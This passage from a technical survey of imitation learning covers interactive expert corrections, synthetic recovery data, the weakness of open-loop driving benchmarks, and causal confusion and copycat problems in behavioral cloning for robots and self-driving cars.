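Human gating requires a person to watch constantly and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues advise against it where people cannot do so. It also departs from the theorem, which assumes labels on all the states that the learner visits. Because the human starts recording only after something has gone wrong, the data shows how to get out of trouble but may contain little about the slightly wrong action a few seconds earlier that led to it.

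Zhang and Cho's *SafeDAgger* uses a second network, the "safety policy," to decide when the expert takes over. The expert drives whenever this network predicts that the learner's steering is about to differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and only those states enter the dataset. In a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks, the learner drove perfectly after three rounds and improved much faster than with DAgger. Both methods trained on equal numbers of new examples, but DAgger had the expert label up to 390,000 states per round and then kept a random sample of 30,000 or fewer.

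The safety policy also works as a backup after training. With it, even the plain clone completed the test laps, with the expert driving 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. But the expert was a program with full knowledge of the track and the other cars, which could take over instantly and never got tired. The experiments therefore show that the method saves labels, but they didn't test whether a human could cope with the handovers. In one further run, the safety policy predicted trouble a second ahead, which would give a person some warning, and training went similarly.

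Predicted disagreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to when a robot needs help. A robot arm can safely differ a lot from the expert while moving through empty space, but a small difference while grasping something can ruin the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two signals. *Novelty* is the disagreement among several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, with later success counting for less. Novelty detects unfamiliar states, and risk detects familiar ones that require precision, such as the moment before a peg enters a hole.

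The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help. If the budget is 1% of steps, the robot sets each threshold at the top 1% of the values it has seen so far. The robot takes back control only when its risk falls below the median and its proposed actions closely match the human's. This stricter test prevents control from switching back and forth.

In a study of ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, Hoque and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58% over the next best algorithm. With a human on call, the robots also succeeded every time in both a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task, but this success rate is for the robot and human together. The robot also has to detect when it needs help. Hoque and colleagues trust its risk estimate only in states similar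 to those in the estimate's training data, and rely on novelty alone in unfamiliar states.

### Robots trained on corrections

By 2025, human takeovers had become a practical way to improve large robot policies. Ordinary robot demonstrations contain few recoveries, the same problem Pomerleau had with good drivers. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7% of episodes.

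Hu and colleagues criticize HG-DAgger because the human usually continues the task from wherever the robot got stuck, so the robot must learn a new skill for each kind of failure. In their method, RaC, the human first moves the robot back to a familiar position, even if this undoes some progress, and then completes the current part of the task. The episode ends there, because later parts would otherwise begin from states that the human helped create and that the robot might not reach by itself.

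Backing up is often easier than finishing the task. A robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable positions, but it must insert the hanger into the collar precisely. Backing up also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing three times in a row is one in eight.

Their robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations. This comparison is rough because the laboratories and robots differed. The comparisons on Hu and colleagues' own robots are better evidence. RaC consistently beat HG-DAgger, and on shirt hanging it needed at most half as much data as training on plain demonstrations did for similar performance. In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode after each takeover worked better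 than letting it continue.

They also found that success rates rose with the number of recoveries the robot made. This is weaker evidence that recoveries cause success, because both measurements come from successive rounds of training, and later policies had more data of every kind.

RaC is still recognizably a form of DAgger. The robot's mistakes determine where the human supplies examples, the new examples are added to the old ones, and the next policy learns to imitate the combined set. Unlike DAgger, RaC drops the robot's actions from any run that needed help and keeps the runs that the robot completed alone. The outcome of a run affects training only through this filter.

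*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, includes human-gated corrections but does not rely on them alone. Amin and colleagues say that these corrections fall short of the ideal supervision that DAgger's theory assumes, because a takeover interrupts the robot, varies in quality between operators, and does little to teach qualities such as speed.

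RECAP obtains the rest from *reinforcement learning*, which improves a policy using the results of its actions. People mark each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the *value function*, learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If the prediction improves by more than expected after an action, the action has a high *advantage*. RECAP labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy to produce either kind when given the matching label. During use, the policy is given the positive label. RECAP always labels human corrections positive, assuming that the expert's actions are good, so for them it reduces to imitation.

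The baseline policy had already learned from demonstrations of the target task. Adding data from the robot's own runs more than doubled successful completions per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on most of the tasks.

Some of the gains came without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous runs raised successful completions per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed to do so. After two rounds of 600 runs without human help, it succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round combined 600 autonomous runs with 360 that included corrections. Completions per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Because the tasks differ, these results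 don't show how much of the improvement came from corrections and how much from reinforcement learning. They show that a robot can learn to avoid a specific mistake without a demonstration of how to fix it, provided that someone judges the outcome and the robot sometimes succeeds by itself.

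## Adding recoveries to the demonstrations (from 2016)

DAgger collects recoveries by letting the learner make mistakes, which is risky when training a car on public roads. From 2016, several groups returned to Pomerleau's approach of adding the missing situations to the demonstrations. The expert then doesn't have to label states that the learner reached, but the designers have to guess which states the learner will reach and find the correct actions some other way.

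### Side cameras

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network that NVIDIA trained to steer a car from a single front-facing camera. The car that collected the data had three cameras behind its windshield. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the center one would see if the car were shifted to either side. Software simulated other shifts, and all rotations of the car, by transforming the image from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This works for an empty road but distorts cars, poles and trees.

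The team calculated the labels geometrically, as had been done for ALVINN's shifted images. It paired each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. The shifts and rotations varied randomly in size, with a standard deviation twice what the team had measured in human drivers.

By March 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane and included extra examples of curves. They first tested the network in a simulator that replayed recorded video, shifting each frame to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a meter from the center of the lane, the simulator counted a human intervention and moved the car back. They counted each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten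 interventions in 600 seconds gave an "autonomy" of 90%.

On real roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, the human driver took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without a takeover.

As with ALVINN, nobody reported a drive by a network trained without the extra views. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) later compared networks in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, changing one factor at a time, and found little benefit from extra cameras. In the town used for training, networks trained with one camera and with three both completed 84% of their trips. In a new town with unfamiliar weather, those trained with one camera completed one trip out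 of 25, and those trained with three completed two. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, and the new town tests how networks handle novelty as well as drift. But they are a reason not to credit NVIDIA's results to the side cameras alone.

### Noise in the expert's controls

Lane keeping has a simple geometric rule for getting back on course, but reaching through a cluttered cupboard does not, so a person has to demonstrate the recovery. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses software to disturb the expert's commands during the demonstration. The robot strays a little, the expert corrects it, and the learner trains on the expert's intended command at each state. This avoids Pomerleau's objection that a driver who swerves on purpose also teaches the swerve, because the learner doesn't train on the disturbances.

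The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make, but that policy doesn't exist yet. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They collect some demonstrations, train a provisional policy π̂, and compare its actions with the expert's. For Gaussian noise, the best-fitting covariance matrix is

Σ̂ = (1/H) E[Σₜ (π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))(π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))ᵀ],

where the inner sum runs over the steps of a demonstration. The matrix captures the direction of the errors as well as their size. If the provisional policy mostly gets one joint wrong, most of the noise goes into that joint. They can then scale the noise up to match a guess at the finished policy's error, since the error measured on the expert's states is likely to be too low.

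In tests with four simulated bodies learning to walk or run from a trained neural network expert, DART matched DAgger on all four. On the most complex, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned over 80% less than the expert. Tuning the noise mattered, because noise of equal strength in every direction did badly.

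In a physical test of DART, a Toyota robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each method. A trial succeeded if the robot found the bottle and cleared a path to it, after which a preplanned motion did the grasping. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for plain cloning. Doubling the scaling factor for the noise reduced DART's success to 72%, perhaps because the people found the robot harder to control. Unlike the camera studies, this experiment compared the same people and the same robot with and without the added recoveries, though it did not include DAgger.

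### Synthetic mistakes and penalties

Disturbing the steering of a real car in traffic is risky, so in *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) created the disturbances in software. They had about 60 days' worth of continuous driving data at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Their network takes a drawing of the scene from above instead of camera images. The drawing shows the road, the intended route, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian, and the network outputs the car's path for the next two seconds. Software can redraw the scene with the car in a different position, without the distortions that come from shifting a photograph.

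ChauffeurNet makes a perturbed example by keeping the start and end of a recorded path, moving its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, and turning the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth curve through the three points. The network learns to produce the second half of this curve, where the car returns to its original path. ChauffeurNet discards curves too sharp to drive and gives perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network does not learn to swerve.

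Some of the new paths run into other cars or off the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose. Good drivers' recordings contain no collisions, so a penalty for collisions would have almost nothing to act on. Their collision penalty measures how much the car's predicted box overlaps the boxes of other road users:

(1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y),

where the sum runs over the pixels of a W × H image, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. Similar penalties apply to leaving the road and to departing from the intended path.

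This creates a conflict when a perturbed path hits something, because the imitation loss rewards copying the path and the penalty discourages it. Their solution, *imitation dropout*, switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the other losses.

A different kind of dropout applies to the car's past motion, one of the network's inputs. An expert about to stop at a sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the deceleration and ignore the sign. When that network drives, nothing starts the deceleration, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the past positions in half the training examples and left only the current one.

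They built up the system in stages and tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Version | Recovers from an off-center start | Hits a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with past-motion dropout | Never | About half the time |
| Perturbations added | Half the time | About half the time |
| Penalties added | Half the time | About half the time |
| Imitation loss at half weight | Always | About half the time |
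| Imitation dropout instead of half weight | Always | 10% |

Training with perturbations alone produced some recovery but did not help the model avoid the parked car. Only the final version usually steered around it. That version was not the best behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. All five also used past-motion dropout, so the comparison does not measure the dropout's contribution, but the final version did respond correctly when the testers added or removed stop signs and vehicles.

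The final version also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues present the road results as videos, without failure rates, and acknowledge that the model was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Why recorded drives are a poor test

The first version of ChauffeurNet predicted the expert's path more accurately than the last version on 10,000 recorded examples, but it drove far worse and never recovered from an off-center start. An engineer choosing between them by open-loop error would therefore have picked the worse model.

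One reason is that the recordings contain few of the states where the two versions differ. Another is that an average does not depend on the order of the errors. If a car travels at 10 meters per second and points one degree too far left for ten seconds, it ends up about 1.7 meters off course, probably out of its lane. If the one-degree error instead switches sides every tenth of a second, the car never strays more than about 2 centimeters. The mean squared error is the same in both cases.

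Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, while the expert program supplied the throttle and brakes, and compared each network's steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the models, in the new town, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that the error predicted driving perfectly. Leaving out the worse models narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation. But two networks with similar prediction errors also drove very differently, with one crashing on every trip and the other completing most of them.

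Better test data greatly improved the correlation, which rose to 0.54 when the recordings included noise in the expert's steering and reached 0.77 with images from side cameras. The side cameras clearly helped testing, though they had made little difference to training. Switching from squared to absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, also helped, raising the correlation to 0.61. Adding up errors over successive steps did no better, which is surprising given how much a steady bias matters.

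### Good scores without looking at the road

Two later benchmarks use recordings of real traffic. The first, nuScenes, became a common test for networks that plan a path directly from camera images. Earlier work had found that a small network could score well on it without any images. Li, Yu and colleagues followed this up in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) with a network that received only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. Its predicted path over the next three seconds was on average 0.35 meters from the human driver's. Two leading camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, averaged 0.46 and 0.37 meters when they also received the car's own motion.

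The data are part of the explanation. In 73.9% of nuScenes the car is driving straight, and a rule that keeps the current speed and direction has an average error of only 0.83 meters. The planners had learned something close to that rule. When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, the planner could no longer detect anything around the car, yet its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the car's reported speed to 100 meters per second, the paths became absurd.

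They also proposed measuring the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. The small network did worse than UniAD on this measure, at 2.9% against 1.6%, so the cameras did help, although this wasn't visible in the usual scores.

The second benchmark, nuPlan, can also score driving. It includes 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities and a simulator that starts from recorded scenes (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). In closed-loop tests, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car being tested. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay theirs.

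In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested several planners in both open loop and closed loop. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules over 15 seconds of simulated driving. All scores are out of 100.

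| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The learned planners with the best open-loop scores drove worst in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that keeps the car in the middle of its lane and a safe distance from the car ahead, beat every learned planner in closed loop. In one scene, IDM drove safely but had a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop it extrapolated its own small errors and veered off the road.

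The IDM planner did just as well against replayed traffic as against nuPlan's reacting traffic, so its performance can't be due mainly to the reacting traffic also running on IDM. PDM-Closed, however, simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best using a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so its scores of 92 and 93 partly reflect a good match with the test.

The car's own motion is less informative here than on nuScenes. A small network that received only the car's current state scored 69 in open loop, well above IDM. Adding the centerline of the planned route raised this to 85. Adding two seconds of past motion instead of the centerline raised the open-loop score to 72, but lowered the closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 51 to 38.

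Dauner and colleagues then won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a combined planner that shows the mismatch between open-loop scores and driving. It uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds, and a network adjusts the rest. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the network doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, attributing its failings to the test data and the measures and noting that it is much faster than simulation. The improvement from 0.39 to 0.77 in CARLA and the road-edge measure on nuScenes both support the first point. Open-loop scores are useful for quickly rejecting bad models if the recordings include recoveries, but they are much less trustworthy for ranking good ones. Closed-loop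 scores also have limits, because every comparison on nuPlan took place in simulation, with perfect information about the map and the other road users.

### Training inside the loop

A simulator that can test a policy on the states the policy reaches can also train it on those states. By 2026, researchers were training simulated traffic this way. Realistic simulators use learned models for the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians. These models usually start out as behavioral clones, so the traffic can drift just as a cloned driver does.

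*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to fine-tuning such models on their own simulated runs. The first uses the recording as a guide. One method, CAT-K, takes the model's most likely actions at each step, follows the one that ends closest to the recorded position, and trains the model to recover from there. Another method, RoaD, runs the model many times and keeps the runs that stay near the recording as new demonstrations. Like Pomerleau's labels, these corrections lead back to a path that a human took. The second approach is reinforcement learning, with a benchmark's realism score as the reward.

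Both approaches might make the traffic too uniform, because a recording contains only one of the many things that could have happened. Hwang and colleagues' own method compares the model's runs with the distribution of real ones, using a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

D = E[log p_model(τ) − log p_data(τ)],

where the average is over runs τ that the model generates. A run that would almost never occur in real traffic makes D large, which discourages drift. Leaving out a rare behavior costs little, however. If 90% of drivers at a junction go straight and 10% turn, a model that always goes straight has a D of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. They therefore add a term that rewards varied runs. They report first place for realism on the test set of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic, and more varied runs than any other reproducible method they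 compared on its validation set. These are results about simulated traffic. They don't establish that a car trained or tested in that traffic would drive better on a road.

Without a simulator, the remaining option is to use the existing recordings differently. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues consider datasets in which every action is the expert's but some situations appear too often or too rarely. This could happen if sensors in different rooms recorded at different rates. Ordinary cloning would then give little weight to the rooms with few recordings, even if the expert spent a lot of time there.

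Their method, DrilDICE, trains the policy against the worst plausible mix of states:

minimize over π the maximum over d of E_d[ℓ(π(s), π*(s))] − λD(d, d_data).

Here d is a candidate distribution of states, d_data is the distribution in the recordings, and λ sets the penalty for moving d away from d_data. With no restrictions, the worst case would put all the weight on the state with the largest error. Seo and colleagues therefore allow only distributions that some policy could produce, so the states at one step must follow from those at earlier steps. In practice, they weight each recorded example according to the policy's current error there and the errors likely to follow.

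In the reported experiments, the method did better than earlier offline methods on a range of deliberately skewed datasets. But it can only reweight recorded states, so it cannot add recoveries that the demonstrations lack.

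## Causal confusion (from 2019)

Adding recoveries changes the situations a policy trains on, but it doesn't control which parts of each situation the policy uses. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imaginary cloned drivers, both networks of the same design. One receives the whole view from inside the car, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard blacked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road the network without the dashboard drives well, while the one with it brakes only if the light is already on.

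Such a rule can be very accurate on recordings. Suppose the expert makes one four-second stop per minute and the network makes 25 decisions a second. The light in each image reflects the previous decision, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first image of the stop and on the first image after it. The rule therefore makes two errors in 1,500 decisions, which is 99.87% accuracy. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

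### Causes, nuisance variables and interventions

A policy's inputs can include *causes*, which influence the expert's action, and *nuisance variables*, which correlate with the action without influencing it. In the example, the pedestrian ahead is a cause and the brake light is a nuisance variable. The light predicts braking because it turned on when the expert braked for the pedestrian a moment ago, and the pedestrian is still there.

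An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting its link to whatever normally determines it. The notation is do(X). In the toy numbers above, the expert is braking in 99 of the 100 images per minute that show the light on, so

p(brake | light on) = 99%.

Now suppose that a mechanic rewires the light to come on at random. The expert ignores it and brakes as often as before, in 100 images out of 1,500, so

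p(brake | do(light on)) ≈ 7%.

For a true cause, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, intervening would change what the expert does.

Letting the clone drive has much the same effect as rewiring the light. In the recordings, the light carried information about the pedestrian because the expert braked for the pedestrian and braking turned on the light. When the clone drives, the light shows only whether the clone was braking a moment ago. A policy that responds to the pedestrian doesn't have this problem, since a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake no matter who is driving.

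The brake light, unlike the ditch that misled Pomerleau's network, would still be a good predictor if the expert were driving. The problem is therefore one of drift rather than novelty, and no number of new recordings of the expert can reveal it.

This also explains how extra information can make a clone worse. In ordinary supervised learning, a useful extra input lowers the error on new examples, and a model with enough data can learn to ignore a useless one. The brake light lowers the error on new recordings too. Nothing in the training procedure favors the pedestrian over the brake light as a cue, and a small light in a fixed place is probably easier to detect.

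### Adding the previous action

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. They replaced it with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper, and left the original images unchanged in the Atari games.

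All the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. Networks that didn't get the previous action as input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did get it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action had both lower validation loss and lower reward.

A statistical test on the recordings could not have singled out the previous action as the false cause. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, between the 0.38 and 0.71 bits shared by the two true causes. A standard check is whether an input still provides information about the action once the previous state and action are known. Each of the three inputs provided at most 0.03 bits, so by this check none of them would count as a cause. The check fails because the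 current state in MountainCar is fully determined by the previous state and action, and so adds no information.

Adding the previous action on purpose is artificial, but a policy that receives past observations can often work it out. As evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's recent positions:

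| Input | Perplexity on recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. A true perplexity is at least 1, so these values are probably its logarithm. The policy with history predicted better, but the one without it drove 86% further. The ranges for collisions overlap a lot, so the difference in distance is more persuasive. Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the expert during data collection, so the data included some recoveries, but these were not enough to prevent the problem.

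### Searching for the right inputs

If an engineer knew which inputs were nuisance variables, deleting them would solve the problem. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose starts by training a single network to act on any of these sets. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros, and the network computes

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so a zero erases that input. The network also receives the mask itself, which lets it distinguish an erased input from one whose value happens to be zero. Each training example comes with a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever inputs remain. MountainCar has three inputs (position, speed and previous action), so there are eight masks, and the right one keeps only the position and the speed.

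The right mask can't be identified from the training error, because including the previous action lowers that error. De Haan and colleagues therefore choose the mask using one of two kinds of intervention.

If an expert is available, the method runs a mixture of the masked policies and finds the states where the policies disagree most on the action. The expert labels only these states, and the masks whose policies best match the labels score highest. In the braking example, an informative state would have a pedestrian ahead and the light off.

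When no expert is available, the method runs the policy with one mask for a whole episode, records the total reward, and repeats with other masks. Trying every mask is impractical when there are many inputs, since even 30 inputs have over a billion masks. The method therefore fits a linear model of the reward, ⟨w, G⟩ + b, where G is the mask and w has one weight per input for how much including that input helps. It draws each new mask with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩, which favors masks with higher predicted reward, and keeps the most probable mask at the end.

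With rewards, the method found the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes and performed almost as well as the clone that was never given the previous action. With expert queries, it also found the correct mask and earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. ChauffeurNet's remedy, randomly erasing suspect inputs during training, helped in both tasks, but less.

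The comparison with DAgger is slightly unequal. The mask search only has to choose among policies it has already trained, and it assumes that deleting inputs will solve the problem, which DAgger does not. The reward version also needs a way to run unproven policies and score the results, which behavioral cloning normally doesn't require. In the Atari games, rewards worked but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's score.

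The method also needs each input to be entirely a cause or entirely a nuisance. Rotating MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input mixed all three, lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. No pixel in an image is a cause by itself, so for the Atari games a separately trained network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to vary independently. The compression alone reduced performance somewhat. In Pong, it separated the factors well enough that changing the numbers the method had labeled as nuisances altered the added symbol but left the ball and paddles in place.

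### Cars that don't restart

A similar failure arose in city driving without anyone adding a misleading input. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained networks in the CARLA simulator to control the steering, throttle and brakes from a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. Some of the cars stopped, for example at a red light, and then never moved again, which the team called the *inertia problem*. A stationary car in the recordings almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the networks had learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

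Deleting the speed input would not be a good solution, because a driver needs to know the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Speed is both a cause of the expert's actions and a misleading cue, so a mask that either keeps or erases it can't separate the two roles.

Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the car's speed as well. To do this, it has to detect things that determine how fast a car should be going, such as traffic lights, bends and free road ahead, which gives the controller an alternative to the speed reading. They tested the change on 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, counting a trip as successful if the car reached its destination in time without a serious collision:

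| Traffic | Training town, without → with speed prediction | New town and weather, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

The gain on empty streets in the new town is large. The gains in dense traffic are less certain, because the success rate there could vary by 38% between networks that differed only in their random seed, even after pretraining to stabilize the results. Some cars still failed to restart.

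All of the training data came from one town. As the training set grew, a larger share of trips ended with the car standing still, and most of the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Codevilla and colleagues say this happened because the variety of the examples grew too slowly compared with the most common behavior.

### Policies that repeat themselves

A single camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent observations, but these can also reveal what the expert just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light. The recorded actions are all "brake" until the light turns green, then all "throttle". A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once on this recording,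 when the light changes, but it would wait forever if it were driving.

Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer past actions from its observations. To check for it, they trained clones on six simulated robots, giving each clone the joint positions from the last two steps but no speeds or forces. They measured how accurately a small network could predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clone was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks, with a prediction error about 8 times lower in Hopper and 38 times lower for a simulated humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn less of the expert's reward. Some of the clones controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started moving.

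Their remedy has three networks. An encoder turns the recent observations into a summary, e, and a decoder chooses the action from e. An *adversary* tries to work out the previous action from e, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would go too far, since the right action is often the same as the last one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action. It then gains nothing from information that the two actions share, so the encoder has no incentive to remove it. The objective is

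minimize over encoder and decoder, maximize over adversary: L(decoder(e), aₜ) + λK − αL(adversary(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁),

where L is a prediction error and λ and α are weights. K is a penalty on the amount of information in e, which discourages the encoder from passing on other unnecessary details.

The total rewards were as follows. DAgger used 1,000 expert labels, except for the humanoid, where it used 500,000.

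| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | With adversary | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

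The adversary improved on plain cloning in every task without any new data, although DAgger did better still. De Haan and colleagues' mask search did worse than the adversary in all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating the inputs into independent factors. Prediction error was again misleading on Hopper, where a version with the adversary but without the information penalty was over ten times worse than the plain clone at predicting the expert's next action, yet scored 683 to the clone's 293.

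In these tasks, a second observation generally helped, but the clones benefited less from it than they could have. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement from the method in their experiments with images, which is an important limitation for robots with cameras.

### Is it just covariate shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal explanation. They argue that in the experiments that add the previous action to the learner's input, the learner can see everything that influences the expert, so no hidden common cause can mislead it. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, ordinary cloning would learn the right behavior. On this view, the clone fails because its data or its model is limited, and its few remaining errors fall in situations that are rare for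 the expert but that the clone's own actions make common.

They distinguish three regimes, according to whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states that the learner reaches:

| Regime | Learner can represent the expert | Expert visits the learner's states | Extra cost of cloning | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero | More data |
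| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most μHCε or H²ε, whichever is smaller | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not always | Up to H²ε | An expert who labels new states |

Here C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The learner's error rate on its own states is therefore at most Cε. Replacing ε with Cε in DAgger's bound, μHε, gives the Goldilocks bound, μHCε.

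For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose *ALICE* (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It runs the learner in a simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then retrains it on the recorded examples, each weighted by the ratio d^π(s)/d^π*(s). The expert doesn't have to label anything new. If the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the extra cost is at most μH(ε + γ). This bound doesn't depend on C because ε is now the weighted error.

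In the brake light example, the recordings contain one image per stop in which the pedestrian is ahead but the light is still off. A clone that fails to brake might spend three seconds, or 75 images, in that situation. ALICE would then count the expert's one image 75 times, raising its contribution to the error from 0.07% to 5%, so training would push the network much more strongly to use the pedestrian. But with the light off, the clone also gets closer to the pedestrian than the expert ever does. No recorded image shows that, so ALICE has nothing to weight, and the problem moves into the hard regime unless the network generalizes from greater distances.

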